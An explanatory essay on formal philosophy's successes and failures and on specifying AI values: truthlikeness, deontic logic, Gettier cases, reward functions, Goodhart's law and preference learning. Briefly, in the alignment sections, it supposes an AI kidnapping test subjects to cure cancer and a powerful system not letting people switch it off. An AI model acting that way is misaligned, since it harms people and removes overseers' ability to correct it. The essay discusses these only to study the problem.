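Logic, probability theory, expected-utility theory and social choice theory all start from a few plausible conditions and prove their results in ways anyone can check. These two features can't fully explain their success, because other attempts at formal philosophy had both and failed. Attempts to define closeness to the truth, obligation and knowledge are among the best known.

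### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

There are eight planets in the solar system. Someone who believes there are nine is wrong, but closer to the truth than someone who believes there are nine billion. Popper needed this idea because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), he held that science aims at the truth and makes progress, but also that its theories are very likely to be false. These views are consistent only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

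In 1963 Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth that needs only logic and Tarski's concept of truth. The *truth content* of a theory is the set of true statements that follow from it, and its *falsity content* is the set of false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content. "More" means that A has everything B has and something else. This works well for true theories. The more that follows from a true theory, the closer it is to the whole truth, and a tautology is the furthest from it.

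In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose A and B are both false theories, and let f be a false statement that follows from A.

- *A cannot have extra truths without extra falsehoods.* Suppose a true statement t follows from A but not from B. Then "t and f" also follows from A, and it is false because f is. It does not follow from B, because then t would follow from B as well.
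- *A cannot have fewer falsehoods without fewer truths.* Suppose a false statement g follows from B but not from A. In classical logic "if f, then g" is true, because f is false. It follows from B, because g does. It does not follow from A, because together with f it would give g.

For example, "there are nine planets, and Mars has two moons" should improve on "there are nine planets", because it adds a truth. But it also adds a falsehood, namely the whole sentence.

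Popper accepted the criticism "within minutes", according to a page from the Swiss university EPFL, and wondered why he had not seen the mistake. He was tempted to compare truth contents alone, but then any addition to a false theory would bring it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers have since proposed many other definitions, which belong to three rival approaches.

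### The logic of obligation

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal logic of obligation, or deontic logic, in 1926. *Mally's Deontic Logic*, by Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, reports that in his system something is obligatory if and only if it is the case, a consequence that almost all later logicians have found unacceptable.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a fresh start in 1951 by copying the logic of necessity. Just as "possible" means "not necessarily not", "permitted" means "not obligatory not". One principle had to go, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often fail to do what they ought to. In its place von Wright put the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Write O(A) for "it ought to be that A". The system that grew out of this work, standard deontic logic, adds three principles to ordinary logic:

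- If O(if A, then B) and O(A), then O(B).
- O(A) and O(not A) are never both true.
- Every logical truth is obligatory. (Von Wright himself rejected this one.)

Kripke's possible worlds soon provided a semantics for the system. O(A) is true in a world if A is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives, the worlds where everything goes as it should. The axioms prove exactly the formulas that are valid under this semantics, so the system worked as mathematics.

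Then in 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need help:

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken show that their most literal translation into standard deontic logic is inconsistent. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the translation is O(g), O(if g, then t), "if not g, then O(not t)", and "not g". The first two give O(t) and the last two give O(not t), which can't both hold in this logic.

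Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten sentence redundant. If the second becomes "if g, then O(t)", it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false first part is true. If the third becomes O(if not g, then not t), it follows from the first, because whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed repairs into five groups. The quickest repair is to allow conflicting obligations, but this makes everything obligatory, because O(t) and O(not t) together give O(t and not t), and everything follows from a contradiction. Another repair uses time. The man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming until it is settled that he won't go, and after that he ought not to. This fails if he has merely decided to stay at home while he could still go. It also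 doesn't solve a puzzle that Forrester published in 1984, in which a man ought not to kill his mother, but ought to kill her gently if he kills her at all. Killing gently is killing, so if he does kill her, the logic implies that he ought to. Time can't separate this obligation from the obligation not to kill her, because both concern the same moment.

In 2002 Carmo and Jones listed nine requirements for a solution. One was that it must not imply that a person ought both to keep a promise and to apologize for breaking it. Their system meets all nine by distinguishing what ideally ought to happen from what actually ought to happen. The encyclopedia's objection is that "ought" seems to have the same meaning in "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologize". It is also unclear which of the two kinds of obligation should guide a person's actions.

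### Definitions of knowledge after Gettier

Several philosophers in the 1950s defined knowledge as, roughly, justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) refuted this definition in less than three pages. In one of its counterexamples, Smith and another man have applied for a job. The president of the company has told Smith that the other man will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in that man's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. The argument assumes only that people can be justified in believing something false, and that careful deduction from a justified belief leads to another justified belief.

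The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described such a case long before Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes his example, from about 770, of travellers who see a mirage and then find water under a rock at the same spot. But Gettier's paper started a long search for a better definition.

One proposal was that people can't know something they inferred from a falsehood. Others replaced justification with a reliable way of forming beliefs, or required the fact to cause the belief. One example is a problem for all three. Henry drives through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and believes it is a barn. He infers nothing from a falsehood, his eyesight is reliable, and the barn causes his belief, but he still seems to be right by luck.

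Robert Nozick held that Henry knows something only if he would not believe it if it were false. Kripke replied by supposing that the fake barns are all green and the real ones red. If the red barn were not there, Henry would not believe he was seeing a red barn, so he meets the condition for "that is a red barn". He doesn't meet it for "that is a barn", because he might be looking at a green fake instead and still believe it was a barn. Ernest Sosa proposed instead that the belief must be true in all nearby possibilities in which Henry holds it. Whether a belief meets this condition depends on which possibilities count as nearby. Timothy Williamson, who accepts a similar condition, says that one may have to decide whether a person knows something before deciding whether the condition holds, so it can't serve as a definition of knowledge.

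In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for refuting any definition of knowledge that adds an independent condition to justified true belief. The recipe starts with a justified belief that meets the extra condition but is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary has good eyesight but mistakes her husband's brother for her husband, and so believes that her husband is in the living room. If her husband is also there, out of her sight, her belief is true only by luck. No definition has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers have concluded that knowledge has no definition of this kind.

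### Comparing the successes with the failures

The table sets the successes beside the failures, with logic divided into valid inference and computation. "Some" and "partly" are rough judgments.

| | Agreed test cases | A few attractive conditions | Checkable proofs | Different approaches that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
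| Rational belief | Some | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rational choice | Some | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Collective choice | Some | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closeness to truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obligation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Seldom needed | No |

Agreement about test cases doesn't distinguish the successful projects from the failed ones. Nearly everyone accepts that nine is a better guess than nine billion, that Chisholm's four sentences are consistent, and that Smith doesn't know who will get the job, and these cases made the failures easy to detect. Decision theorists never agreed about Allais's choices or Newcomb's boxes, yet expected-utility theory flourished. Proof doesn't distinguish the two groups either, since a proof of a few lines refuted Popper's definition.

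Agreement between different approaches was strong evidence for Turing's definition of computation, but deontic logic had such agreement too. Besides the versions based on axioms and ideal worlds, Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson each defined "it ought to be that A" as "necessarily, if A does not happen, someone has broken the rules". McNamara and Prakken treat this as another formulation of the standard system, so Chisholm's puzzle affects it as well. Kreisel feared that the definitions of computation might share a mistake in the same way. Agreement is stronger evidence when the approaches have different starting points, and the deontic approaches all borrowed from the logic of necessity, while Turing started from how a clerk calculates with pencil and paper.

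Many of the lasting results are negative, such as those of Gödel, Turing and Arrow. The failed projects also produced negative results that few philosophers dispute, such as those of Tichý and Miller, Chisholm and Gettier, but these were narrower than Arrow's. Tichý and Miller refuted one definition, and anyone was free to propose another. Chalmers describes this pattern in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, noting that refuting a crude version of a view usually leads its supporters to a more sophisticated one. Arrow proved that no possible rule can meet all of his conditions, so anyone proposing a rule has to give up at least one of them. Among the failed projects, Zagzebski's recipe comes closest to such a general result, but its last step is a judgment about an example rather than a deduction.

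Having users outside philosophy is a more promising explanation, since all the successful theories have many. Deontic logic has some in computer science, where it has been used to specify who may open a file, what a system should do after a fault, and how a library's database should treat the rule that readers return books within three weeks. Each of these tasks requires reasoning about a rule that people or machines may break. Yet at the end of the 1990s, McNamara and Prakken found very few applications in research on AI and law, where one would expect the most. Some of that field's key concepts, such as "negligent", are only partly about obligation, and its researchers often preferred tools with a longer history in computing.

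Outside users can also tolerate flaws that philosophers can't. A programmer who never encounters Chisholm's puzzle has no reason to solve it, just as a statistician can publish results without settling where priors come from. So outside use helps explain why a theory stays in use despite its problems, but not why people found it useful in the first place.

### Structure without content

A better explanation is that the successful theories mostly constrain how a person's commitments fit together and leave the choice of commitments open. Logic does not supply premises, probability theory does not supply priors, and expected-utility theory does not supply utilities. Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given. An atheist and a believer can therefore use the same logic, and a saint and a murderer can both maximize expected utility. If people can accept a theory without giving up any of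 their convictions, they have less reason to look for the kind of deniable premise that Chalmers finds in most philosophical arguments.

Several failures fit this explanation well. In his inductive logic, Carnap tried to derive the priors themselves. Popper tried to rank theories using only what follows from them and whether it is true. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and roughly equally informative, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no definition that considers only content and truth value can rank the first above the second. Ranking them requires a measure of how serious each error is, which Popper's definition didn't allow for.

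Philosophers who tried to define knowledge wanted to determine which beliefs count as knowledge. Economists have a useful theory of knowledge that doesn't answer that question. The example of Aumann's theorem starts with a list of which numbers Maya and Tom can each tell apart. The theorem is about what follows from such a list, so proving it didn't require a solution to Gettier's problem.

Obligation is harder to fit. Standard deontic logic also leaves the content open, because it doesn't specify which worlds are ideal. Its fault was in the structure. Every world is either ideal or not, so the logic cannot represent better and worse ways of falling short. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead, and David Lewis developed the idea in 1974. Suppose the ranking for Chisholm's man, from best to worst, is:

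1. He goes and tells his neighbours he is coming.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home but tells them he is coming.

"Given A, it ought to be that B" is now true if B holds in the best worlds where A holds. In the best world overall, he goes and tells them, so he ought to go. That world is also the best of those where he goes, so if he goes, he ought to tell them. In the best world where he stays, he doesn't tell them, so if he stays, he ought not to tell them. All four of Chisholm's sentences can then be true together.

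This success came from treating obligation more like preference, with a ranking as the input. But the resulting theory does not allow us to infer "he ought not to tell them" from "given that he stays, he ought not to tell them" and "he stays". Many people think that drawing such conclusions is the point of having conditional obligations. Restoring this inference while keeping its counterpart, which goes from O(g) and "given g, it ought to be that t" to O(t), brings back Chisholm's contradiction. So to succeed, a project must leave content open, and people must also agree on which inferences the structure should preserve.

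Computation is a different kind of exception. Turing's definition fully determines which functions are computable, so the user has nothing to fill in. Perhaps it was accepted because it concerns one narrow ability, following rules with pencil and paper, and nobody's moral or religious convictions depended on the answer.

The line between structure and content is also less clear than it looks. Savage saw independence as a matter of consistency, while Allais thought it forbade people to care about certainty, which is an ordinary thing to care about. Independence met far more resistance than transitivity, as one would expect if people accept formal constraints more readily when the constraints don't restrict what they can value. Still, eight cases are a small sample, and explaining successes after the fact is easier than predicting the next one.

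### Settled questions that leave philosophy

Perhaps the successes look unusual only because questions tend to leave philosophy once they are settled. Williamson (2005) points out that philosophers tolerate so much dissent that someone can always challenge an assumption behind a solution and still count as doing philosophy. Progress therefore tends to take the form of new disciplines, such as logic and formal semantics, in which people are less free to dissent in this way. If settled questions always leave, the ones that remain will be unsettled, however good philosophers are at their job.

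Chalmers agrees that selection is part of the explanation but gives two reasons why it cannot be all of it. First, the new disciplines often didn't settle the original question. Psychology has done little to settle how mind and body are related, and linguistics has not settled the deepest questions about meaning, although logic and physics have come closer. Second, selection doesn't explain why some questions were easier to settle than others. Unless that was luck, which Chalmers finds implausible, something about the questions must have made the difference.

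The history of deontic logic supports Chalmers here. Computer scientists adopted it while Chisholm's puzzle was still unsolved, which shows that a subject can move to another discipline with its old disputes unresolved.

### Who did the work?

An explanation less flattering to philosophers is that mathematicians and economists did most of the work. Kolmogorov and von Neumann were mathematicians, Arrow was an economist, and Gödel and Turing did their main work in mathematics. Popper, von Wright and Gettier, by contrast, were philosophers.

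Philosophers produced some of the successes, and mathematicians and scientists had failures and errors too. Hilbert was one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, and his programme failed. Cox was a physicist, and his theorem had a gap that took decades to repair. Among philosophers, Ramsey sketched the derivation of credences and utilities long before Savage completed it, Kripke gave modal logic its semantics, Gibbard proved one of the central theorems about voting, and Tichý and Miller found the flaw in Popper's definition. It is also harder to decide who counts as a philosopher in earlier periods, as Chalmers notes about physics, because "philosophy" once covered a much broader field.

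Outsiders may have brought a different purpose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numbers to use in game theory, and Arrow began with shareholders who disagreed about investments. Neither project required a definition of happiness or justice. Philosophers interested in happiness and justice for their own sake would have found it harder to leave them out.

### Is mathematics necessary for philosophical progress?

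Leitgeb goes further than most defenders of formal methods in holding that progress in almost every area of philosophy will eventually require mathematics, though he accepts that it is not yet useful in some areas. He would count clear definitions such as Tarski's among the benefits, and he points to formal work in metaphysics and ethics as well as in logic.

Critics worry that formal methods can lead philosophers to study toy examples because the mathematics can handle them, train students in technique at the expense of judgment, and pay more attention to the model than to what it represents. Numbers can also create false confidence, as when economists treat unmeasurable uncertainty as measurable risk. Leitgeb answers that people can misuse mathematics in physics and medicine too, and nobody proposes to do without it there.

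That answers the objection about costs, but it doesn't show that mathematics is necessary. Gettier's paper uses only elementary logic, and its conclusion is about as secure as anything in the theory of knowledge. Chisholm's puzzle also began with four ordinary sentences. But nobody would have found Gödel's or Arrow's theorem by thinking about examples. There is much better support for the narrower claim that mathematics is necessary for proving what no possible theory can do.

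Philosophers' use of formal methods has changed since then. In *Changing Use of Formal Methods in Philosophy*, Fletcher, Knobe and colleagues compared papers in *Philosophical Studies*, a general journal, from three years between 2005 and 2009 and three between 2015 and 2019. Of the 909 papers they examined, 191 (21%) used formal methods that contributed to the argument. Papers that merely used letters as names were not counted.

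| | 2005–2009 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and set theory | 15.4% | 14.7% |
| Probability, decision theory, statistics and causal models | 3.0% | 9.3% |

Decision and game theory grew most, to about six times their earlier share, but the increase in the second group remained significant without them. The increase occurred in several areas, including the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mind. Fletcher and colleagues say that one journal may not be typical, since its editors' preferences could affect the figures. The study also measures how often philosophers use these methods, not how often the methods settle a question.

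### AI systems and philosophical arguments

If philosophers had mainly lacked the skill or patience to prove theorems, AI systems should now make a large difference. These systems prove hard theorems and can translate research papers into a language that software can check. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of research in economics and computation, written with AI in the proof assistant Lean. By July 2026 the library contained 20 complete papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and nearly a million lines of code. Its subjects included auctions, matching markets and voting.

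In Garg's method, a language model extracts the definitions and theorems from a paper and writes them in Lean with their proofs. Lean checks that each proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the paper's author intended. Garg finds that errors are most common in translating the paper into formal statements. The definitions and main theorems therefore go into a short separate file, which people review and a language model also checks. People do not need to read the proofs, which can run to more than a hundred thousand lines.

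This is a small version of the problem with Carnap's explications, which no proof can show to be correct. In economics the informal statement is usually already mathematical, so reviewers can often quickly settle whether the formal version matches it. For concepts like "knowledge" or "obligation", most of the disagreement is about the translation into formal terms.

Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, is nonetheless optimistic in *AI for Philosophy*. Strohmaier wrote in October 2026 that there were no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. But AI had already disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and found a new way to multiply matrices, and Strohmaier thinks this level of ingenuity is enough for useful work in philosophy. AI systems could formalize many published theories and search for counterexamples to them. They could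 also trace connections between distant debates, which matters because a question in metaphysics may depend on questions about language or physics.

Strohmaier expects decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of knowledge and belief) and axiomatic metaphysics to be among the most promising areas for AI, since their results are easier to verify. The failed projects fit this view. An AI system that could test thousands of definitions would probably have found the flaw in Popper's definition within seconds, and it might show that some list of requirements for a logic of obligation is impossible to meet. Showing that people should accept the requirements would be much harder. The lack of solved problems so far is weak evidence either way, because few philosophers have tried to use AI like this.

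In November, *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) described a larger attempt, a prototype called Pensatura that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building to answer philosophical questions, at first about AI research. It records the premises of each argument, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and the objections to both. It uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. The project already processes about two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site where the post appeared, doubts that philosophy is mainly a matter of producing answers. Clay asked philosophers to help work out what would count as success for such a system's philosophy.

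## Can what an AI should value be written as a formula?

Training an AI system to act requires some standard of success. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the standard is a reward function, a rule that gives numerical scores to the system's situations, actions or answers. Training changes the system so that its total reward tends to rise. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of such scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the truth of this "reward hypothesis" depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

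For chess, a programmer can write the reward function by hand, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer to a question about grief. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, estimates one from people's choices:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one in each pair.
2. Engineers fit a reward function to these choices. In a common version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. If people pick A 73% of the time, A should score about 1 point more.
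3. Further training makes the system more likely to give answers with high scores.

Some newer methods learn from such comparisons without a separate reward function, as Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Either way, the result is a formula of sorts, with a vast number of fitted parameters that nobody chose individually. Even if only one person's values mattered, it would be hard to know whether such a formula had captured them.

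### The case for an exact definition

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser warned against overrating Solomonoff's theory but also described a case where formalization went well. Philosophers had long asked how people can learn what causes what, and some thought this required experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds. Muehlhauser hoped that work on the goals of an advanced AI could move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering in the same way.

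*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) set out a research agenda for MIRI that included value specification, the problem of how to state what an AI system should pursue. Suppose someone tells a very capable system to cure cancer, and it kidnaps people to use as test subjects. The person meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that instruction relies on a great deal of shared human knowledge. Even if the system worked out what the person meant, it might not care, just as people use contraceptives although they know that natural selection favoured sex for reproduction.

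Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems to learn human values from examples, much as programs learn to recognize cats. They thought it implausible to write those values down by hand, even for simple tasks. But if the examples label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may also count mechanical dolls that imitate happiness as good. A good method would detect that the examples don't cover this case and refer it to a person. Soares and Fallenstein therefore hoped mainly to formalize the problem of learning values.

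They defended doing the theory first by comparing it to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but his description gave programmers something definite to approximate.

John Wentworth gave another argument in *Why Agent Foundations?*, based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. According to a well-known story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it produced made tiny useless ones, and when the planners rewarded weight instead, it made huge useless ones. Wentworth argues that some definitions don't have to fail like this. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio. Making sure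 that the signal has zero correlation with the secret isn't enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret is 0. If the signal and the secret have zero *mutual information*, meaning that they are statistically independent, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the signal.

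Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name" and hopes to find one for goals, for optimization and perhaps for human values. A reader objected that nobody can confirm that a real device leaks exactly zero information. Wentworth answered that a definition doesn't have to be exact if it is nearly right everywhere. If a proxy for true value is never wrong by more than ε, the option with the highest proxy score may be overrated by ε and the best option underrated by ε, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best option. A proxy is dangerous when it is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in the unfamiliar ones that a powerful optimizer might bring about.

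### When does a proxy do harm?

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model of this danger by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose the value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible world has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If an AI system starts from x = y = 3 and maximizes happiness alone, it ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. In this model, maximizing a proxy always drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used for those things could raise the proxy instead.

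But the harm depends on the starting point. If x and y both start at 2, the same process raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth shows that harm is certain in the long run if the proxy omits something that is not yet at its minimum, and every world where that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition seems to hold for many things people value but can't easily measure.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where optimizing an imperfect reward past some point often made performance on the true goal worse. One remedy is to stop optimizing when that performance starts to fall. Neth points out that, for a powerful AI system, this depends on people noticing in time and on the system letting them switch it off. Requiring the system to satisfy the expected-utility axioms doesn't help, because a system that maximizes the wrong quantity also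 satisfies them.

A correct formula would not be enough either. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization make a trained system depart from even a well-stated objective.

### What happened to MIRI's agenda

Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety research, assessed MIRI's work on ideal reasoning and decision-making, including logical uncertainty, while MIRI was still pursuing it. He thought there was only about a 10% chance that this work, even if it matured, would significantly help people build safe systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Training systems on human examples and judgments looked more promising to him, partly because a system with only a vague idea of what people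 want could still tell that they don't want to be killed.

Soares replied that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon shows how basic theory helps people choose the right tools and judge whether they are making progress. Dewey still favoured funding some of MIRI's research because few others would do it. He was more positive about value specification, which had interested more AI researchers.

AI companies have since relied mostly on methods of the kind Dewey preferred. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that MIRI would now prioritize public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time. It then closed its Agent Foundations team, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by Abram Demski (2024), a former member of the team. An employee quoted in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* still considered the team a great success because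 many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. These decisions don't show that value specification is impossible, since MIRI's doubt was about whether the problem would be solved in time.

### Which goals can a reward function express?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when a goal can be written as a reward function. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. Write t·A for history A with one extra step, t, at the start. In terms of utilities, the fifth axiom is

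u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. Adding the same first step to two histories can therefore shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if each step has a reward r(t) such that

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for waiting, and γ is always 0.9. Then "deliver, wait, deliver" is worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, while "wait, deliver, deliver" is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. This reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest step. The fifth axiom makes this possible. Without it, one could still define each step's reward as the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change might require a complete memory of the past.

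*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In a version of its main example, a robot visits the front gate of a house each night and then the back gate, and it can lock each gate or leave it open. The owner wants exactly one gate locked and doesn't mind which. Suppose the robot earns *a* for locking the front gate, *b* for leaving it open, *c* for locking the back gate and *d* for leaving it open. The two acceptable plans earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable plans earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to their fifth axiom. Locking the back gate is better if the front is open and worse if it is locked, so the choice at the front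 gate reverses the preference at the back.

This failure is easy to repair. If the robot's observations at the back gate include whether the front is locked, it can get a reward of 1 for doing the opposite. Abel and colleagues also give a fast procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a small, fully described environment, or shows that none exists. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know where the system will be used.

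More memory doesn't help with some other goals. Suppose a company wants as much average profit as possible while keeping its average emissions within a limit:

| Plan | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | Exactly at the limit |
| B | $30 | 1 tonne over |
| C | $0 | 1 tonne under |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one that picks A or C and one that picks B or C. The first averages $5 and the second averages $15. Both stay within the limit on average, so the company prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function expresses the company's goal.

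The theorem doesn't show that every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a drawback of completeness, that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has to treat all outcomes as comparable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for expressing three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture.

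### What behaviour reveals

Even if a person's values fit a reward function, someone still has to find it. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the function from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't determine it without an assumption about how the person chooses. Suppose Hugo always takes tea when he could have coffee:

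| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How Hugo chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards |

All three explanations fit everything Hugo does. Watching him in more situations would not show which is right, since someone could extend each explanation to cover the new choices. Yet an AI system that accepted the second explanation would try to keep him away from tea.

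Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity, as Solomonoff did, by the length of the shortest program. A programmer could construct any of the three explanations from a record of Hugo's behaviour with a few short instructions, but a realistic account of his aims, biases and lapses would need a longer program. For any such account, there is another of about the same length that reverses both his rewards and his way of choosing. Program length depends on the programming language, as it does with Solomonoff's prior, and they assume a reasonable one.

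People do manage to infer one another's preferences, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and that an AI system would need some of these built in. These assumptions are also bridging premises. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour plus a few modest assumptions, such as that people rarely choose what they like least.

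Economists face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that choices don't determine a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. If researchers can assume the reward, for instance that a player wants to win, they can use the choices to estimate the player's beliefs instead. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and looking for the answer that does best if the least favourable one is true. This guards against a wrong guess, but it gives little guidance when the evidence fits both a reward function and its exact opposite, as it does for Hugo.

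### Are preferences the right target?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2024. According to Smart and colleagues' summary, they object that much alignment research assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data makes them safe. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the objection to the first assumption. Someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and someone who scrolls for hours may be interested or addicted, but a ranking of their options does not show which. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible, and people need those reasons to apply a value in an unfamiliar situation.

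Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that preferences don't settle this. That seems to be a good objection to taking preferences at face value, but not to using them as evidence. Neth also points out that a true utility function can be as complicated as we like and can include fairness and justice. But nobody can write such a function down, and the simple ones that people can write are open to Goodhart's law. Neth compares this with Goodman's objection to Carnap, because in both cases the mathematics works only after someone has made a choice that it doesn't supply.

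In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values faces three problems that make one another worse. Facts about what people choose do not entail what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale. And AI systems change the world in ways that change what value words mean. For example, a system trained to ask for consent might become so trusted that people agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and its designers' concept of consent would not cover this.

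Armstrong and Mindermann described the first problem, and their answer was to add assumptions. For the second, researchers can represent values with several reward functions and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri objects that the system must still pick one option, so it has to either weight the values or choose arbitrarily. But an arbitrary choice between two options is harmless if neither is better, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The third problem is the most serious. Spizzirri takes it as a reason to keep revising specifications, not to avoid them altogether.

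### Written principles and judgement

AI companies now also state values in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

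This avoids reducing every value to a number in advance, but someone or something still has to interpret the words. Spizzirri remarks that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They prefer "thick" models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it connects with others, so that an assistant asked about health might learn that the user wants vitality more than a long life. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. Current practice also still uses numbers, because developers can turn judgments about whether an answer follows the principles into numerical rewards.

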